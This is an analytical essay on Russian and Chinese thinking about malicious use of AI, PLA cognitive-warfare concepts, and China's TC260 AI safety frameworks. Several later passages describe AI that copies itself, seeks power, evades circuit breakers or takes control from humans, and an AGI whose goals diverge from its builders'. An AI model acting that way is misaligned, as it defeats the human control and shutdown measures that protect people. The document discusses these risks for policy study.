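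The first level is an odd kind of malicious *use*, because it doesn't require anyone to use AI. A case from Gabon shows why the category may still be useful. On 1 January 2019 the president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a genuine video that some people took for a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup a few days later. Pashentsev calls the mistake the reason for the coup attempt, which overstates its role. Bongo had suffered a stroke and spent months abroad, so the soldiers had other grounds for doubting that he could govern. But the case suggests that suspicion of deepfakes can cause trouble even when the video is real. Pashentsev nevertheless puts the case under the third level.

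Pashentsev ranks the third level highest because reliable psychological control over an enemy would make the other two auxiliary, though he says nobody had such control when he wrote. In 2021 he listed eight advantages that AI might bring to psychological warfare and judged that only two, the volume and speed of messages, had been achieved. In a revised list of nine, in the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's report, he counts six as achieved, including data processing and prediction. He still doesn't count the credibility of the messages or their intellectual and emotional force, and persuasion experiments can test both of these. The ninth advantage, a higher level of thinking, would require general or strong AI.

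The report forecasts that threats will grow at all three levels. Pashentsev recommends that BRICS countries develop their own AI, and he proposes a network that would translate their leading media and research journals into one another's languages without relying on English or on American platforms. The report doesn't cover what these countries were already doing about the threats, which it says needs separate study.

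### What nineteen experts said

For the 2021 questionnaire, Pashentsev invited 58 specialists from 14 countries to answer thirteen questions, nine of them open-ended. Nineteen people from ten countries took part, two of whom filled in a joint form. Seven were Russian and three Vietnamese. In the two closed questions about the world as a whole, Pashentsev asked how much malicious use of AI raises the threat to international psychological security.

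| Answer | In 2021 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly | 5 | 10 |
| Noticeably | 10 | 9 |
| Only slightly | 4 | 0 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |

In their open-ended answers, experts described psychological manipulation as the main threat to their own countries. Most supported international cooperation but expected serious obstacles. Six ranked China first in Northeast Asia for level of threat, although none of the experts came from China, Japan or Korea. Pashentsev had reserved researchers from the region for a separate survey.

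The results show what a small group of specialists believed, but they can't establish that the threat was growing. The group was also not very independent of Pashentsev, who already knew and had worked with seven of the nineteen respondents. Two respondents, Vitali Romanovski and Sergey Sebekin, later wrote chapters of the BRICS report. Pashentsev discloses how he selected the respondents and lists the narrow range of countries among the study's limitations.

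The dissenting answers are more informative than the totals. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who study systems that detect and respond to emotion, wrote that researchers had documented manipulation of social media during elections in Brazil, the United States, Spain, Britain and Nigeria. They added that nobody had proved it changed any result, and that it might never be possible to prove, because people vote for so many reasons. Matthew Crosston, the only American, did not fully accept the first question. He wanted people to learn that malicious use of AI exploits their own failure to judge information, and he objected to treating it as a threat comparable to physical weapons.

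Pashentsev notes that no expert blamed AI as such. They had little occasion to, since he had asked about malicious use.

### The system, its owners or public fear

In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's report, Pashentsev discusses AI that might act against people on its own. He distinguishes general AI, which could do any task a person can, from strong AI, which would also have something like human consciousness, with desires, intentions and a will. He expects all malicious use to come from people until strong AI exists, but thinks strong AI could itself become malicious, especially if it developed in bad conditions and under harmful influences.

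Many alignment researchers would reject this division, because an AI system can pursue a goal nobody intended without being conscious or malicious, as the agent that went to the coin's old spot did. If a far more capable system made the same kind of mistake, the absence of malice would not make it safe. Pashentsev comes close to this worry when he considers AI that could do scientific research better than any human. He writes that some of the knowledge it produced could destroy society even without malicious actors. He does not develop the point, and soon returns to who might turn such a system into a weapon.

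Bazarkina and Pashentsev are as pessimistic about controlling superintelligence as many alignment researchers are. They argue that neither selfish groups nor humanity as a whole could control the rapid progress from general AI to superintelligence. They also suggest that a superintelligence, having its roots in human civilisation, might refuse to tolerate the threat of world war or the pollution of the planet. Or people might get only a more powerful machine, which acts on command and is as good or bad as whoever commands it. They discuss who will build superintelligence and whether cyborg technology and genetic engineering could help people keep up, rather than methods for giving a system safe goals.

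Pashentsev thinks most of the near-term danger from AI comes from its owners, above all the large American technology companies and the government that works with them. He welcomes a March 2024 meeting in Beijing at which Western and Chinese scientists discussed "red lines" for AI, but he doubts that Western rulers will stop seeking global dominance through AI without radical change at home, such as "anti-oligarchic transformations". An alignment researcher would ask what happens if a well-meaning owner builds a system that nobody can control, and by Bazarkina and Pashentsev's own argument about superintelligence, good ownership would not be enough.

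Public fear is the third possible source of danger, and Pashentsev is inconsistent about it. In 2021 he called major public concerns about AI "completely unfounded" and worried that they would produce new Luddites. In 2024 he listed horror stories about mass unemployment as a first-level threat, yet predicted that AI would eventually make unemployment much worse. These views are consistent only if what counts as a first-level threat depends on the speaker's motives, which are hard to establish.

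He explains Western distrust of AI as distrust of the institutions that direct it, and cites polls showing that few Americans have confidence in Congress or big business. This may be right for the United States. But in the 17-country survey he cites, Finns trusted AI least, at 16%, though their trust in public institutions is unusually high.

### The 2018 report from Oxford and elsewhere

The best-known English-language work on the subject is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. They divide threats into those against digital security (e.g. automated phishing), physical security (e.g. drones that carry explosives) and political security, which covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. They expect AI to make attacks cheaper, more effective and harder to trace, and to allow new kinds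 of attack.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues for two of their threats: the repurposing of commercial systems such as drones, and attacks launched from a great distance. They add the effect on people who were nowhere near the attack. Brundage and colleagues treat a drone bombing as a physical attack, whereas Bazarkina and Pashentsev also ask what media coverage of it might do to relations between countries. This addition matters because terrorists usually want to frighten far more people than they can kill.

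The Russian group also covers topics that Brundage and colleagues leave out. The 2018 report looks only about five years ahead, so it does not deal with superintelligence, and it deliberately excludes indirect dangers such as mass unemployment. It has no equivalent of the Russian group's first level, at which talk about AI is itself the threat. However, Brundage and colleagues say much more about technical defences and about what AI researchers should do, such as considering whether to publish a dangerous finding in full. The Russian group's recommendations are mostly for governments and international bodies, and include education, monitoring and new research centres.

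The sharpest difference is over governments that use AI against their own citizens. Brundage and colleagues count state surveillance as a threat to political security and consider such dangers greatest in authoritarian states. The chapter on China in the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's report lists Western reports of AI surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, under first-level threats, as part of a campaign to discredit Chinese AI. It argues that Chinese police use predictive systems regardless of a suspect's nationality, and that surveillance in the United States is just as developed. The comparison with the United States may be a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't affect whether the reports are true. The scheme thus lets an author treat evidence of a malicious use of AI as an attack on the government responsible.

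### Cases, numbers and employers

The chapter on Russia has the same weakness. Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe plenty of crime inside the country, but in the political cases Russia is always the target. These cases include Google's 2017 decision to rank the state outlets RT and Sputnik lower in its results, and a 2020 American advertisement with a deepfake of Putin. The advertisement urged Americans to protect their democracy and ended with a notice that the footage was not real, so it is a weak example of psychological warfare against Russia. The chapter mentions the American accusation that Russia interfered in the 2016 election only as background to the measures against RT and Sputnik, and it includes no Russian influence operation as a case.

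Pashentsev's position helps to explain this. He works for the foreign ministry's academy, first presented the topic at a round table in the ministry in November 2018, and directs the centre that published both the questionnaire and the BRICS report. A Russian state foundation and Vietnam's Academy of Social Sciences paid for the questionnaire. Given these ties, readers can infer little from the group's silence about Russian operations. The wider network also includes academics at American and other foreign universities, who helped to edit several chapters of the BRICS report. Pashentsev concedes in the report that AI systems in BRICS countries could also come to serve malicious people within those countries.

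Many of the statistics come from companies that sell protection against the threats they measure. Sumsub, which verifies customers' identities, reported that it detected ten times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in 2022. Arkose Labs, which sells defences against bots, found that fake account creation on dating sites rose by more than 36,000% in a single quarter. Both companies see real attacks, but an increase as large as 36,000% mostly reflects how few such accounts Arkose Labs had counted before.

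Claims about public opinion have less evidence behind them. Pashentsev writes that an AI avatar helped Yoon Suk-yeol win South Korea's 2022 presidential election. Seven million people visited the avatar's website, which indicates curiosity, but Pashentsev cites no estimate of how many votes the avatar changed. He also describes CounterCloud, an experimental system that produced disinformation automatically for less than $400 a month and, according to its developer, was convincing 90% of the time. The developer never released it on the internet, so the experiment showed how cheap such articles had become but not whether readers would believe them.

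The evidence is much better for fraud, where investigators can often trace the deception and count the money lost. In September 2021, for example, criminals used a deepfake of the Russian banker Oleg Tinkov to lure people to a page that collected their names, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers. Such cases show that AI can help deceive individuals, which is much less than the control over public consciousness that Pashentsev fears.

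## How do Chinese military writers expect AI to act on human minds?

Officers and scholars of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect AI to make propaganda cheaper, and many think it will also change what armies fight over. In their view, the side that thinks better and faster will win, and the minds of commanders, soldiers and civilians will become targets in their own right. Chinese theorists have also made AI the next stage in a theory of history.

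### Each form of war has its own superiority

A "form of warfare" (*zhanzheng xingtai*) is the way armies fight in a given age. Chinese theorists, who take the idea from Friedrich Engels and Mao Zedong, believe each form follows from the technology and economy of its age. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the PLA and the Communist Party leadership officially define the current form and base the country's military guidelines on it. Theorists usually count four forms so far: cold weapons such as swords, hot weapons such as guns, mechanised warfare and informatised warfare. They expect the next to be intelligentised warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), in which AI is central. China's 2019 defence white paper placed it "on the horizon".

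Each of the modern forms has a matching superiority, the advantage an army needs in order to win.

| Form of war | What armies rely on | Superiority they seek |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised | Tanks, ships and aircraft | Firepower and manoeuvre, with control of land, sea or air |
| Informatised | Sensors, networks and precision weapons | Information: a clearer picture than the opponent has |
| Intelligentised | AI, autonomous weapons and teams of people and machines | Intelligence: faster and better decisions, and disruption of the opponent's thinking |

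*Zhizhiquan* means "supremacy of intelligence", where "intelligence" means intellect, not espionage. Suppose two armies have equally good satellites and both see the same fleet leave port. Neither has an information advantage, so the army that first works out what the fleet is doing and acts on it gains the upper hand. The American strategist John Boyd described such decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Chinese authors want their army to complete this loop faster than the enemy. To do so, it needs better algorithms, more and better data, and the ability to interfere with the thinking of people in the enemy's command system, who can be frightened or confused however good their software is.

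This reasoning applies best when people and machines share command. If machines ever ran an army by themselves, an enemy could frighten only political leaders and the public.

### Six assumptions about AI

Puranen and Kukkola studied Chinese books, articles and newspaper commentaries from the same years as their Russian sources, and found six core assumptions:

1. Robots and autonomous weapons will do more and more of the fighting. They need no cockpit or life support, their makers can copy software instead of training pilots, and they feel neither fear nor fatigue.
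2. AI will transform the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. A commander would set a broad objective and choose among plans that the system proposed. Chinese authors call this partnership "hybrid intelligence".
3. Armies will reorganise. Changing groups of people and small machines will gradually replace large, expensive equipment such as destroyers, and people will move to the rear.
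4. War will expand into the cognitive domain, where the two sides will compete for supremacy of intelligence.
5. War and peace will become harder to tell apart, because states will use economic, cyber and psychological pressure to break an opponent's resistance without open fighting.
6. AI will transform military power itself, and an army that masters it first could overtake a stronger one.

In a 2021 book on intelligentised war, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng forecast that machines will take over military work in stages. Until about 2030, AI will handle routine tasks such as analysing intelligence. Around 2050, autonomous drones and small swarms will increasingly fight without human direction. In a later "mature phase", which Hu and Sun do not date, artificial general intelligence will take charge of whole formations and decide for itself how to plan and conduct operations. If that AI's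 goals differed from those of the state that built it, the situation would be close to what alignment researchers call loss of control, which Chinese civilian frameworks for AI risk also discuss.

Not everyone in the PLA wants machines to command. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes an internal debate in which Wang Ronghui, a well-known PLA scholar, argues that working with machines makes an army more efficient but that winning still takes human initiative and creativity. Landoni's *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese authors usually want to combine the commander's judgement with the machine's speed, and do not see AI as a rival to human intelligence.

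In work published in 2018, Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University argues that autonomous weapons will make war cheaper and politically easier, because governments will lose equipment instead of soldiers. He expects this to lower the threshold for using force, so that great powers with many such weapons use it more often against weaker opponents. He thinks they might even fight limited wars against each other, mainly with robots and in seas or deserts far from population centres, because robotic forces make escalation easier to manage. The subtitle of the Japanese edition of his book on intelligentised war describes it as a new kind of war that is "gentle to people".

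Robots seem more likely to make wars more frequent than to make them gentle. A state that had lost its robots in a desert would have to accept defeat, send people, or attack the factories that supplied its opponent, and factories tend to be near cities. The weaker states that Pang expects great powers to attack would mostly have people at the front. Even if each war killed fewer people, more frequent wars could kill more in total.

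### From American officers' minds to Chinese public opinion

The term "cognitive domain" comes from the United States. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019), in *Cognitive Domain Operations*, traces it to a July 2001 Department of Defense report to Congress on network-centric warfare, the idea that forces can decide and act faster if they share information through a network. The report placed a cognitive domain beside the physical and information domains. Alberts (2001), a US defence publication from the following month, has a chapter called "Cognitive Domain".

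Like the Americans, early Chinese authors were largely interested in how well their own forces understood a battle. In *Characteristics of the Cognitive Domain Operations Envisaged by the PLA*, Naganuma (2025), of Japan's defence ministry, cites an August 2003 article on network-centric warfare in the Chinese army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. The article divided cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and the decisions based on them.

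Some of the borrowing was almost literal. In a 2017 *PLA Daily* article, Zhu Xueling and Zeng Huafeng of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology listed the elements of "cognitive space" as leadership, morale, cohesion, training and experience, situational awareness, and public opinion. The first five appear in the same order in a 2005 Pentagon document that Naganuma quotes.

The biggest change was in whose minds the authors wrote about. Beauchamp-Mustafaga dates it to 2013–2016, when PLA authors began to worry that the United States was using the internet to undermine Communist Party rule. They had seen protesters organise through social media in Iran in 2009 and in the Arab Spring, and believed Washington was behind such movements. They soon saw that China could use the same methods. By 2016, they were writing in Chinese military journals about peacetime operations against foreign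 populations.

Chinese and American authors have sometimes misread each other. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that some Chinese authors wrongly described an American army concept as focused on the cognitive domain, apparently because they had relied on other Chinese accounts of it. American authors now often treat cognitive warfare as a Chinese idea. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) credits the PLA with introducing it over a decade ago, but Naganuma cites a 1998 American air force study with "cognitive war" in its title.

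### Targets, messages and feedback

Cognitive domain operations (*renzhiyu zuozhan*) act on how people perceive, think and decide. Liu Shuguang, a Chinese author whom Naganuma quotes, describes them as a contest over consciousness and thinking, in peace and war, in which one side selects, processes and transmits information to influence judgement and win people over. Most of the older Chinese terms for psychological and public opinion warfare describe many of the same activities.

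Attackers want commanders and political leaders to decide wrongly or too late, troops to lose their morale, members of the elite to doubt their own ideology, and citizens to distrust their government and one another. In 2014 Zeng listed four tactics: manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing the way elites think, and taking apart the symbols of national identity. In 2021 Ilnitsky described much the same attack on Russia and called it mental war. Both thought that the West had used such methods on Moscow.

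AI would make these operations more precise. Several Chinese texts each describe part of the process, which is to profile people, send them tailored messages and then measure the response.

The first step in profiling people is to measure their psychology. In August 2018, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology proposed "cognitive survey technology", which would turn psychological indicators into measurable signals of what people perceive, remember, feel and need. More recent PLA writers discuss "cognitive modelling", which Landoni explains as building computer models of how a particular target takes in information, so that planners can predict how the target will react to a message and test it in simulation.

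A message then has to suit its audience, and language has been an obstacle. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Taiwan's defence ministry counted 272 items of disinformation in about a week. Naganuma notes that differences between mainland and Taiwanese usage exposed the Chinese effort. He expects that generative AI could remove this clue and make the operations much harder to counter.

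In June 2019, writers from Base 311, the PLA's main psychological warfare unit, proposed replacing hand-run fake accounts with software that would generate posts, adapt them and choose when to publish them. The software would use feedback to improve its own work. Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy offer evidence on whether anyone has built such a system. The unit's engineers had acknowledged in 2018 that the PLA had done little research on technology for operations on mainstream social networks.

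These proposals resemble Russian reflexive control, which also requires a model of how the opponent thinks. But Naganuma finds that China has no equivalent scientific theory, despite its ancient tradition of "attacking the heart". Chinese authors put more hope in data, computing and brain science.

Some writers want to reach the brain directly. Major General He Fuchu predicted in 2017 that the human brain would become a new combat space, and that victory would require biological, mental and intelligence dominance. Landoni reports that military institutes have studied brain signals and put implants in primates, and that others have worked on steering drones by neural signals. Landoni also warns that ambitious claims are not operational capabilities, and cites a RAND study that found China's abilities in cognitive modelling uncertain and possibly limited. Some in the PLA also doubt that brain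 science will yield such weapons soon, and Naganuma cites a 2021 *PLA Daily* article as an example.

Part of this research concerns the PLA's own soldiers. A PLA university and a civilian university have developed a device that uses brain signals to train special forces' visual perception. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes research at the National University of Defense Technology on using subliminal messages, which people take in without noticing, to lower Chinese soldiers' resistance to political indoctrination. The university tried some of these tactics on its own students.

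### Breaking the will to fight

An operation of this kind can succeed even if nobody believes the attacker's story. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) lists the intended effects as slower decisions, a divided society and a weaker will to fight. For example, if residents of a blockaded city dismiss both the rumours that food has run out and the mayor's assurance that it has not, the mayor can no longer organise them.

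Senior officers connect this aim with Sun Tzu's ideal of subduing an enemy without battle. Guo Yunfei, the head of a PLA university, and Qi Jianguo, a former deputy chief of staff, both hold that control of the cognitive domain could make this possible, according to an article on the American website War on the Rocks. Naganuma also found a more modest version in the Chinese press, in which cognitive operations make victory certain after a little fighting.

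A recent Chinese proposal gives the will to fight a still larger role. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026), in *Total War on Taipei*, analyse an article from the March 2025 issue of *Military Art*, a journal the PLA circulates only internally. The article's writers, mostly researchers at the Academy of Military Science, discuss how to subdue a very large city, evidently Taipei. Older Chinese theory held that an army loses when it can no longer get the information it needs. They hold that it loses when its people and leaders accept defeat, so blockade and firepower are meant largely to make them accept it. AI plays a limited part, mainly through deepfakes and algorithms that choose what each audience sees.

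Chinese analysts believe that the United States has already shown how this works. In early 2022 American officials predicted that Russia would defeat Ukraine quickly. According to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA analysts call the prediction a "cognitive smoke bomb" that led Russia to underestimate its opponent. A simpler explanation is that the officials were wrong. They had reason to be candid, and Moscow had already planned for a short war.

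The idea of winning by breaking civilian morale has a poor record. Takagi (2022), a colonel in Japan's army, compares it in *New Tech, New Concepts* with the theory of Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who argued in the 1920s that bombed populations would force their governments to make peace. Takagi writes that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing in the Second World War, though historians still argue about whether the atomic bombs made Japan surrender. AI-made messages might likewise frighten people without making them give up.

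### National cognitive security

The defensive side of the theory is older than most of the offensive proposals. Zeng and his colleague Shi Haiming introduced "national cognitive security" in a 2013 article and developed it in a book on "mind superiority" the next year. Meng Haohan and Lan Peixuan, of the same university, extended the concept to AI in 2023. According to Darbey's summary in *China and Cognitive Warfare* (2024), they argue that the state has to protect the population's "social cognition" from anyone who tries to control it with deepfakes, social media bots and precisely targeted algorithms.

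Zeng proposed five measures:

1. Strengthen ideals and beliefs, and hold to the country's ideological position.
2. Guard against "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that cast doubt on its record.
3. Find a national cultural identity in the encounter with Western culture.
4. Take part in the international governance of cyberspace, and build a network security system.
5. Support research on cognitive defence.

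The first three remedies would make it harder to publish an honest history of the famine of 1959–1961, but would not help anyone tell a forged video from a real one. The harm is to citizens' thinking, but the remedies suggest that the aim is to protect the Party's authority. Darbey connects them with Xi Jinping's campaigns to crowd out competing narratives. Pashentsev's idea of psychological security has a similar gap, because it does not settle who decides which influences are harmful.

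Fear of foreign manipulation does have some basis. In March 2024, Reuters reported that Donald Trump had in 2019 authorised a covert CIA campaign on Chinese social media. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then accused the United States of spreading false information about China for years as a form of cognitive warfare.

Chinese officials link defence and attack. Meng and Lan wanted China to build a firewall against foreign information and spread its own narratives abroad. In October 2023, the state broadcaster's Party leaders called for a stronger ability to win international "cognitive wars". Naganuma considers it rare for a Party or government body to say this publicly.

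### Opportunity in Beijing, threat in Moscow

Puranen and Kukkola find that Chinese and Russian authors hold similar views on many points. Both expect autonomous weapons to spread, think AI will help win the contest for information, and measure themselves against the United States. They differ more in their hopes and fears about the change.

| Question | Chinese authors | Russian authors |
|---|---|---|
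| What does AI change? | The whole form of war | The effectiveness of existing methods |
| What is AI's role in command? | It forms a "hybrid intelligence" with people | It supports human commanders |
| How will it affect military organisation? | Extensively | They hardly discuss it |
| How does it affect minds? | It opens a new kind of cognitive warfare | It strengthens information war, which they describe in cultural and geopolitical terms |
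| What concerns them most? | A chance to overtake the United States | Strategic stability, deterrence and sovereignty |

Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China may be optimistic because it is a rising power. A country that is behind in the current form of war can gain if the form changes, because its rival's lead in older equipment then matters less. Many Chinese scholars believe that China could challenge American dominance even if only a small share of its forces used AI in this way. Russia, by contrast, is already a great power because of its nuclear arsenal, which AI might make vulnerable.

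Chinese writers see AI more as an opportunity when they discuss weapons and command than when they discuss minds. Those who developed the concept of national cognitive security started from a threat, and they fear as strongly as Ilnitsky does that foreigners will corrupt the nation's beliefs.

The sources may also exaggerate the contrast. The Russian sample consists mainly of journal articles, while the Chinese one includes whole books about the future of war, which tend to be bolder. Russia now depends heavily on Chinese technology, and Puranen and Kukkola think this could bring the two countries' ideas closer, with China's probably dominant. They see Russian traditionalism and pride in being a great power as obstacles.

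### How much of this is doctrine?

In 2022 Takagi thought that the most ambitious ideas had official backing. He argued that the core of intelligentised warfare was using AI to directly control the will of an enemy's top decision-makers. His main example was a scenario by Pang in which tiny robots reach a president or commander unnoticed and make threats, while disinformation prepares the public to accept the resulting change of policy. Takagi acknowledged that the scenario was not an official plan, but he found it remarkable that Xi had adopted the theory Pang had worked on since 2004.

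The evidence shows only that China's leaders adopted part of this thinking. The 2019 white paper mentions intelligentised warfare but, as Naganuma points out, not cognitive domain operations. The leaders could accept that AI will change war without accepting one officer's account of how.

Four years later, *War on the Rocks* asked Takagi to reassess his argument. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) says people often mistake Chinese cognitive operations for an attempt at dramatic "mind control". He analysed military theory essays published in *PLA Daily* in 2023 and 2024. Most of those on AI covered practical uses such as battlefield awareness, support for commanders' decisions and unmanned weapons. Authors who discussed cognitive operations mainly meant mass persuasion. He now considers the direct manipulation of senior leaders "largely theoretical".

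Other Western authors are more alarmed. Gershaneck (2026), in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, says that the Communist Party seeks "cognitive dominance", which he equates with mind control. The phrase may describe what some Chinese authors want, but their wanting it is not evidence that China can achieve it. The Diplomat (2024) reports growing hope in the PLA of winning without physical combat, but judges that technical limits make it unlikely that anyone could win a war in the cognitive domain. Small Wars Journal cites research from Taiwan which concluded that China's campaigns there had not been very effective.

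Chinese officers publish many personal theories, and foreign readers have mistaken them for policy before. Two air force colonels published *Unrestricted Warfare* in 1999. China never adopted it as official strategy, but the English translation was subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*. It is also a mistake to dismiss everything short of doctrine. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) called a text on intelligentised air war an internal report, although the PLA's own newspaper had published it. A US Air Force research institute translated the text and said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", which is a more useful description. Editors at an official newspaper would be very unlikely to print a view that the leadership rejected, but printing it does not commit the air force to anything.

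Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga say that the *Military Art* article is not yet doctrine. They take it seriously because the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, oversees the journal, and because the proposal fits "national total war", a strategy of mobilising civilian institutions alongside the army. The article also appeared after the period Takagi studied, in a kind of journal he did not sample, and PLA authors may well be bolder in private than in a newspaper foreigners read. Even so, one article is little evidence of what the PLA as a whole intends. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga propose two better signs: whether the PLA includes the concept in its exercises aimed at Taiwan, and whether China keeps investing in the cognitive capabilities the concept requires.

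## How does China's national security thinking treat loss of control over AI?

Much of the Chinese writing on loss of control over AI comes from civilian regulators, Party journals and national security scholars. These writers take the danger seriously and place it in a long list of threats, under a doctrine whose first priority is the survival of Communist Party rule.

### Political security comes first

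In April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission, Xi Jinping set out the "comprehensive national security concept" (*zongti guojia anquan guan*). It covered eleven fields: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. Xi called the people's security its purpose and political security its root. In official usage, political security means the security of the Party's leadership and of the socialist system. A video that convinced millions of people that officials had hidden an epidemic could count as a threat to political security, whether it was forged or genuine.

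The list has since grown to some twenty fields, including AI, according to Party study materials from 2022. The Commission discussed AI in May 2023, at a meeting that Xi chaired. According to OODA Loop, an American technology news site, the meeting called for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security" and for better security governance of internet data and AI. Scientists and technology executives in the United States had just warned that AI endangered humankind, so news reports covered the two statements together, although they addressed rather different concerns. PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks* (2023) reports that China spends more on its police and security personnel than on its military, which gives an idea of how much political security matters in practice.

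The doctrine is broad enough to have several referent objects at once. Officials who write about AI under it often name citizens, the state, the Party and humanity in one document as what must be protected.

### Twenty-six risks, with loss of control at the end

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, catalogued these concerns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The framework lists 26 risks, half inherent in the technology and half arising from its use.

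| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models, data and systems | 13 | Opaque reasoning, poisoned training data, foreign disruption of the chip supply |
| Use: cyberspace | 5 | False content that harms "ideological security", automated cyberattacks |
| Use: real world | 3 | Crime, help with making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
| Use: cognitive | 2 | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare |
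| Use: ethical | 3 | Discrimination, disruption of the traditional social order, uncontrollable AI |

The entry on cognitive warfare is a civilian counterpart to PLA writing about operations on the mind. Without naming an attacker, it describes people using AI to spread fake news, interfere in other countries' affairs and shape public values with social media bots.

Uncontrollable AI is the last of the 26 risks on TC260's list. TC260 says that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Apart from self-awareness, this is close to what English-speaking alignment researchers describe. Oddly, TC260 put it under "ethical risks", straight after an entry on changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education.

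TC260 also matched each group of risks with technical measures. To counter cognitive warfare, it recommended more research on detecting AI-generated content. For the ethical risks, it recommended filtering training data to prevent discrimination and fitting AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls. An emergency control would help engineers shut down a faulty system in a power station, but it would be much less useful against a system that had already copied itself to other computers, the case TC260 had described.

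### What version 2.0 changed

TC260 released a second version on 15 September 2025, together with the country's computer emergency response centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI, guided the project, and that leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part. The preface attributes the update to AI progress "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. The preface mentions reasoning models and small, efficient open models that almost anyone can run.

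Version 2.0 describes uncontrollable AI in nearly the same way, repeating the points about outside resources, self-copying, self-awareness and power, and adding that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence. TC260 made larger changes to the importance it gives the danger and to the remedies. Preventing loss of control is now one of the principles of governance. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, and requires value alignment and that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control".

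A circuit breaker works only if the system can't evade it, and a system whose goals matched its operators' would have no reason to try. Value alignment therefore matters more than its place in an appendix suggests.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 brings existential risks into policy considerations. Both wrote commentaries explaining the document to Chinese readers, and Wang's appeared on the regulator's website, so their praise is unsurprising. But the commentaries show which changes informed Chinese readers were meant to notice.

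Other additions concern misuse and social disruption. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Flaws in such a model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can retrain it to make "malicious models". TC260's only remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Better assessment would also not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the model.

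*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a new third category of "derivative" risks, which come from the large-scale adoption of AI. TC260 expects AI to reduce the value of labour, use more electricity, land and water, and make some users emotionally dependent on humanlike products. Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale.

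Sheehan and Singer think the Framework is mainly for readers in China, although its non-binding status and official English translation could suggest that it is diplomacy. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, and China took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had also published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. This is good evidence that officials mean to use the Framework, though it doesn't show which of its nearly thirty risks they care about most.

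### What the rules require

China's binding rules on AI mostly concern the content that models generate. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, companies must register any public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and the service must pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 details these requirements in 31 risk categories.

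A company could meet these requirements by training its model not to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, without showing assessors whether the model would resist being shut down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems and does less to prevent catastrophes. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has driven the binding rules, and they don't expect that to change.

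China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. They may be right, but the phrase is weak evidence. *Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the phrase could refer to a wave of forged videos as easily as to a system that escapes its developers' control. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. From these guidelines, Zhang and colleagues mention AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering and hidden backdoors, all of which need a human attacker.

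Zhang and colleagues want China to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and which safeguards would then apply. For example, a laboratory might promise to test each new model for the ability to copy itself to other computers, and to hold back any model that could. Zhang and colleagues argue that such policies would suit China's existing emergency system, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

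### What "control" refers to

Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable" (*kekong*). DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* points out that the word may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) also has more than one meaning, at least in English versions of Chinese texts.

| Phrase in English | Source | What has to be controlled |
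|---|---|---|
| "autonomously controllable" | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Chips and software, which China should make itself |
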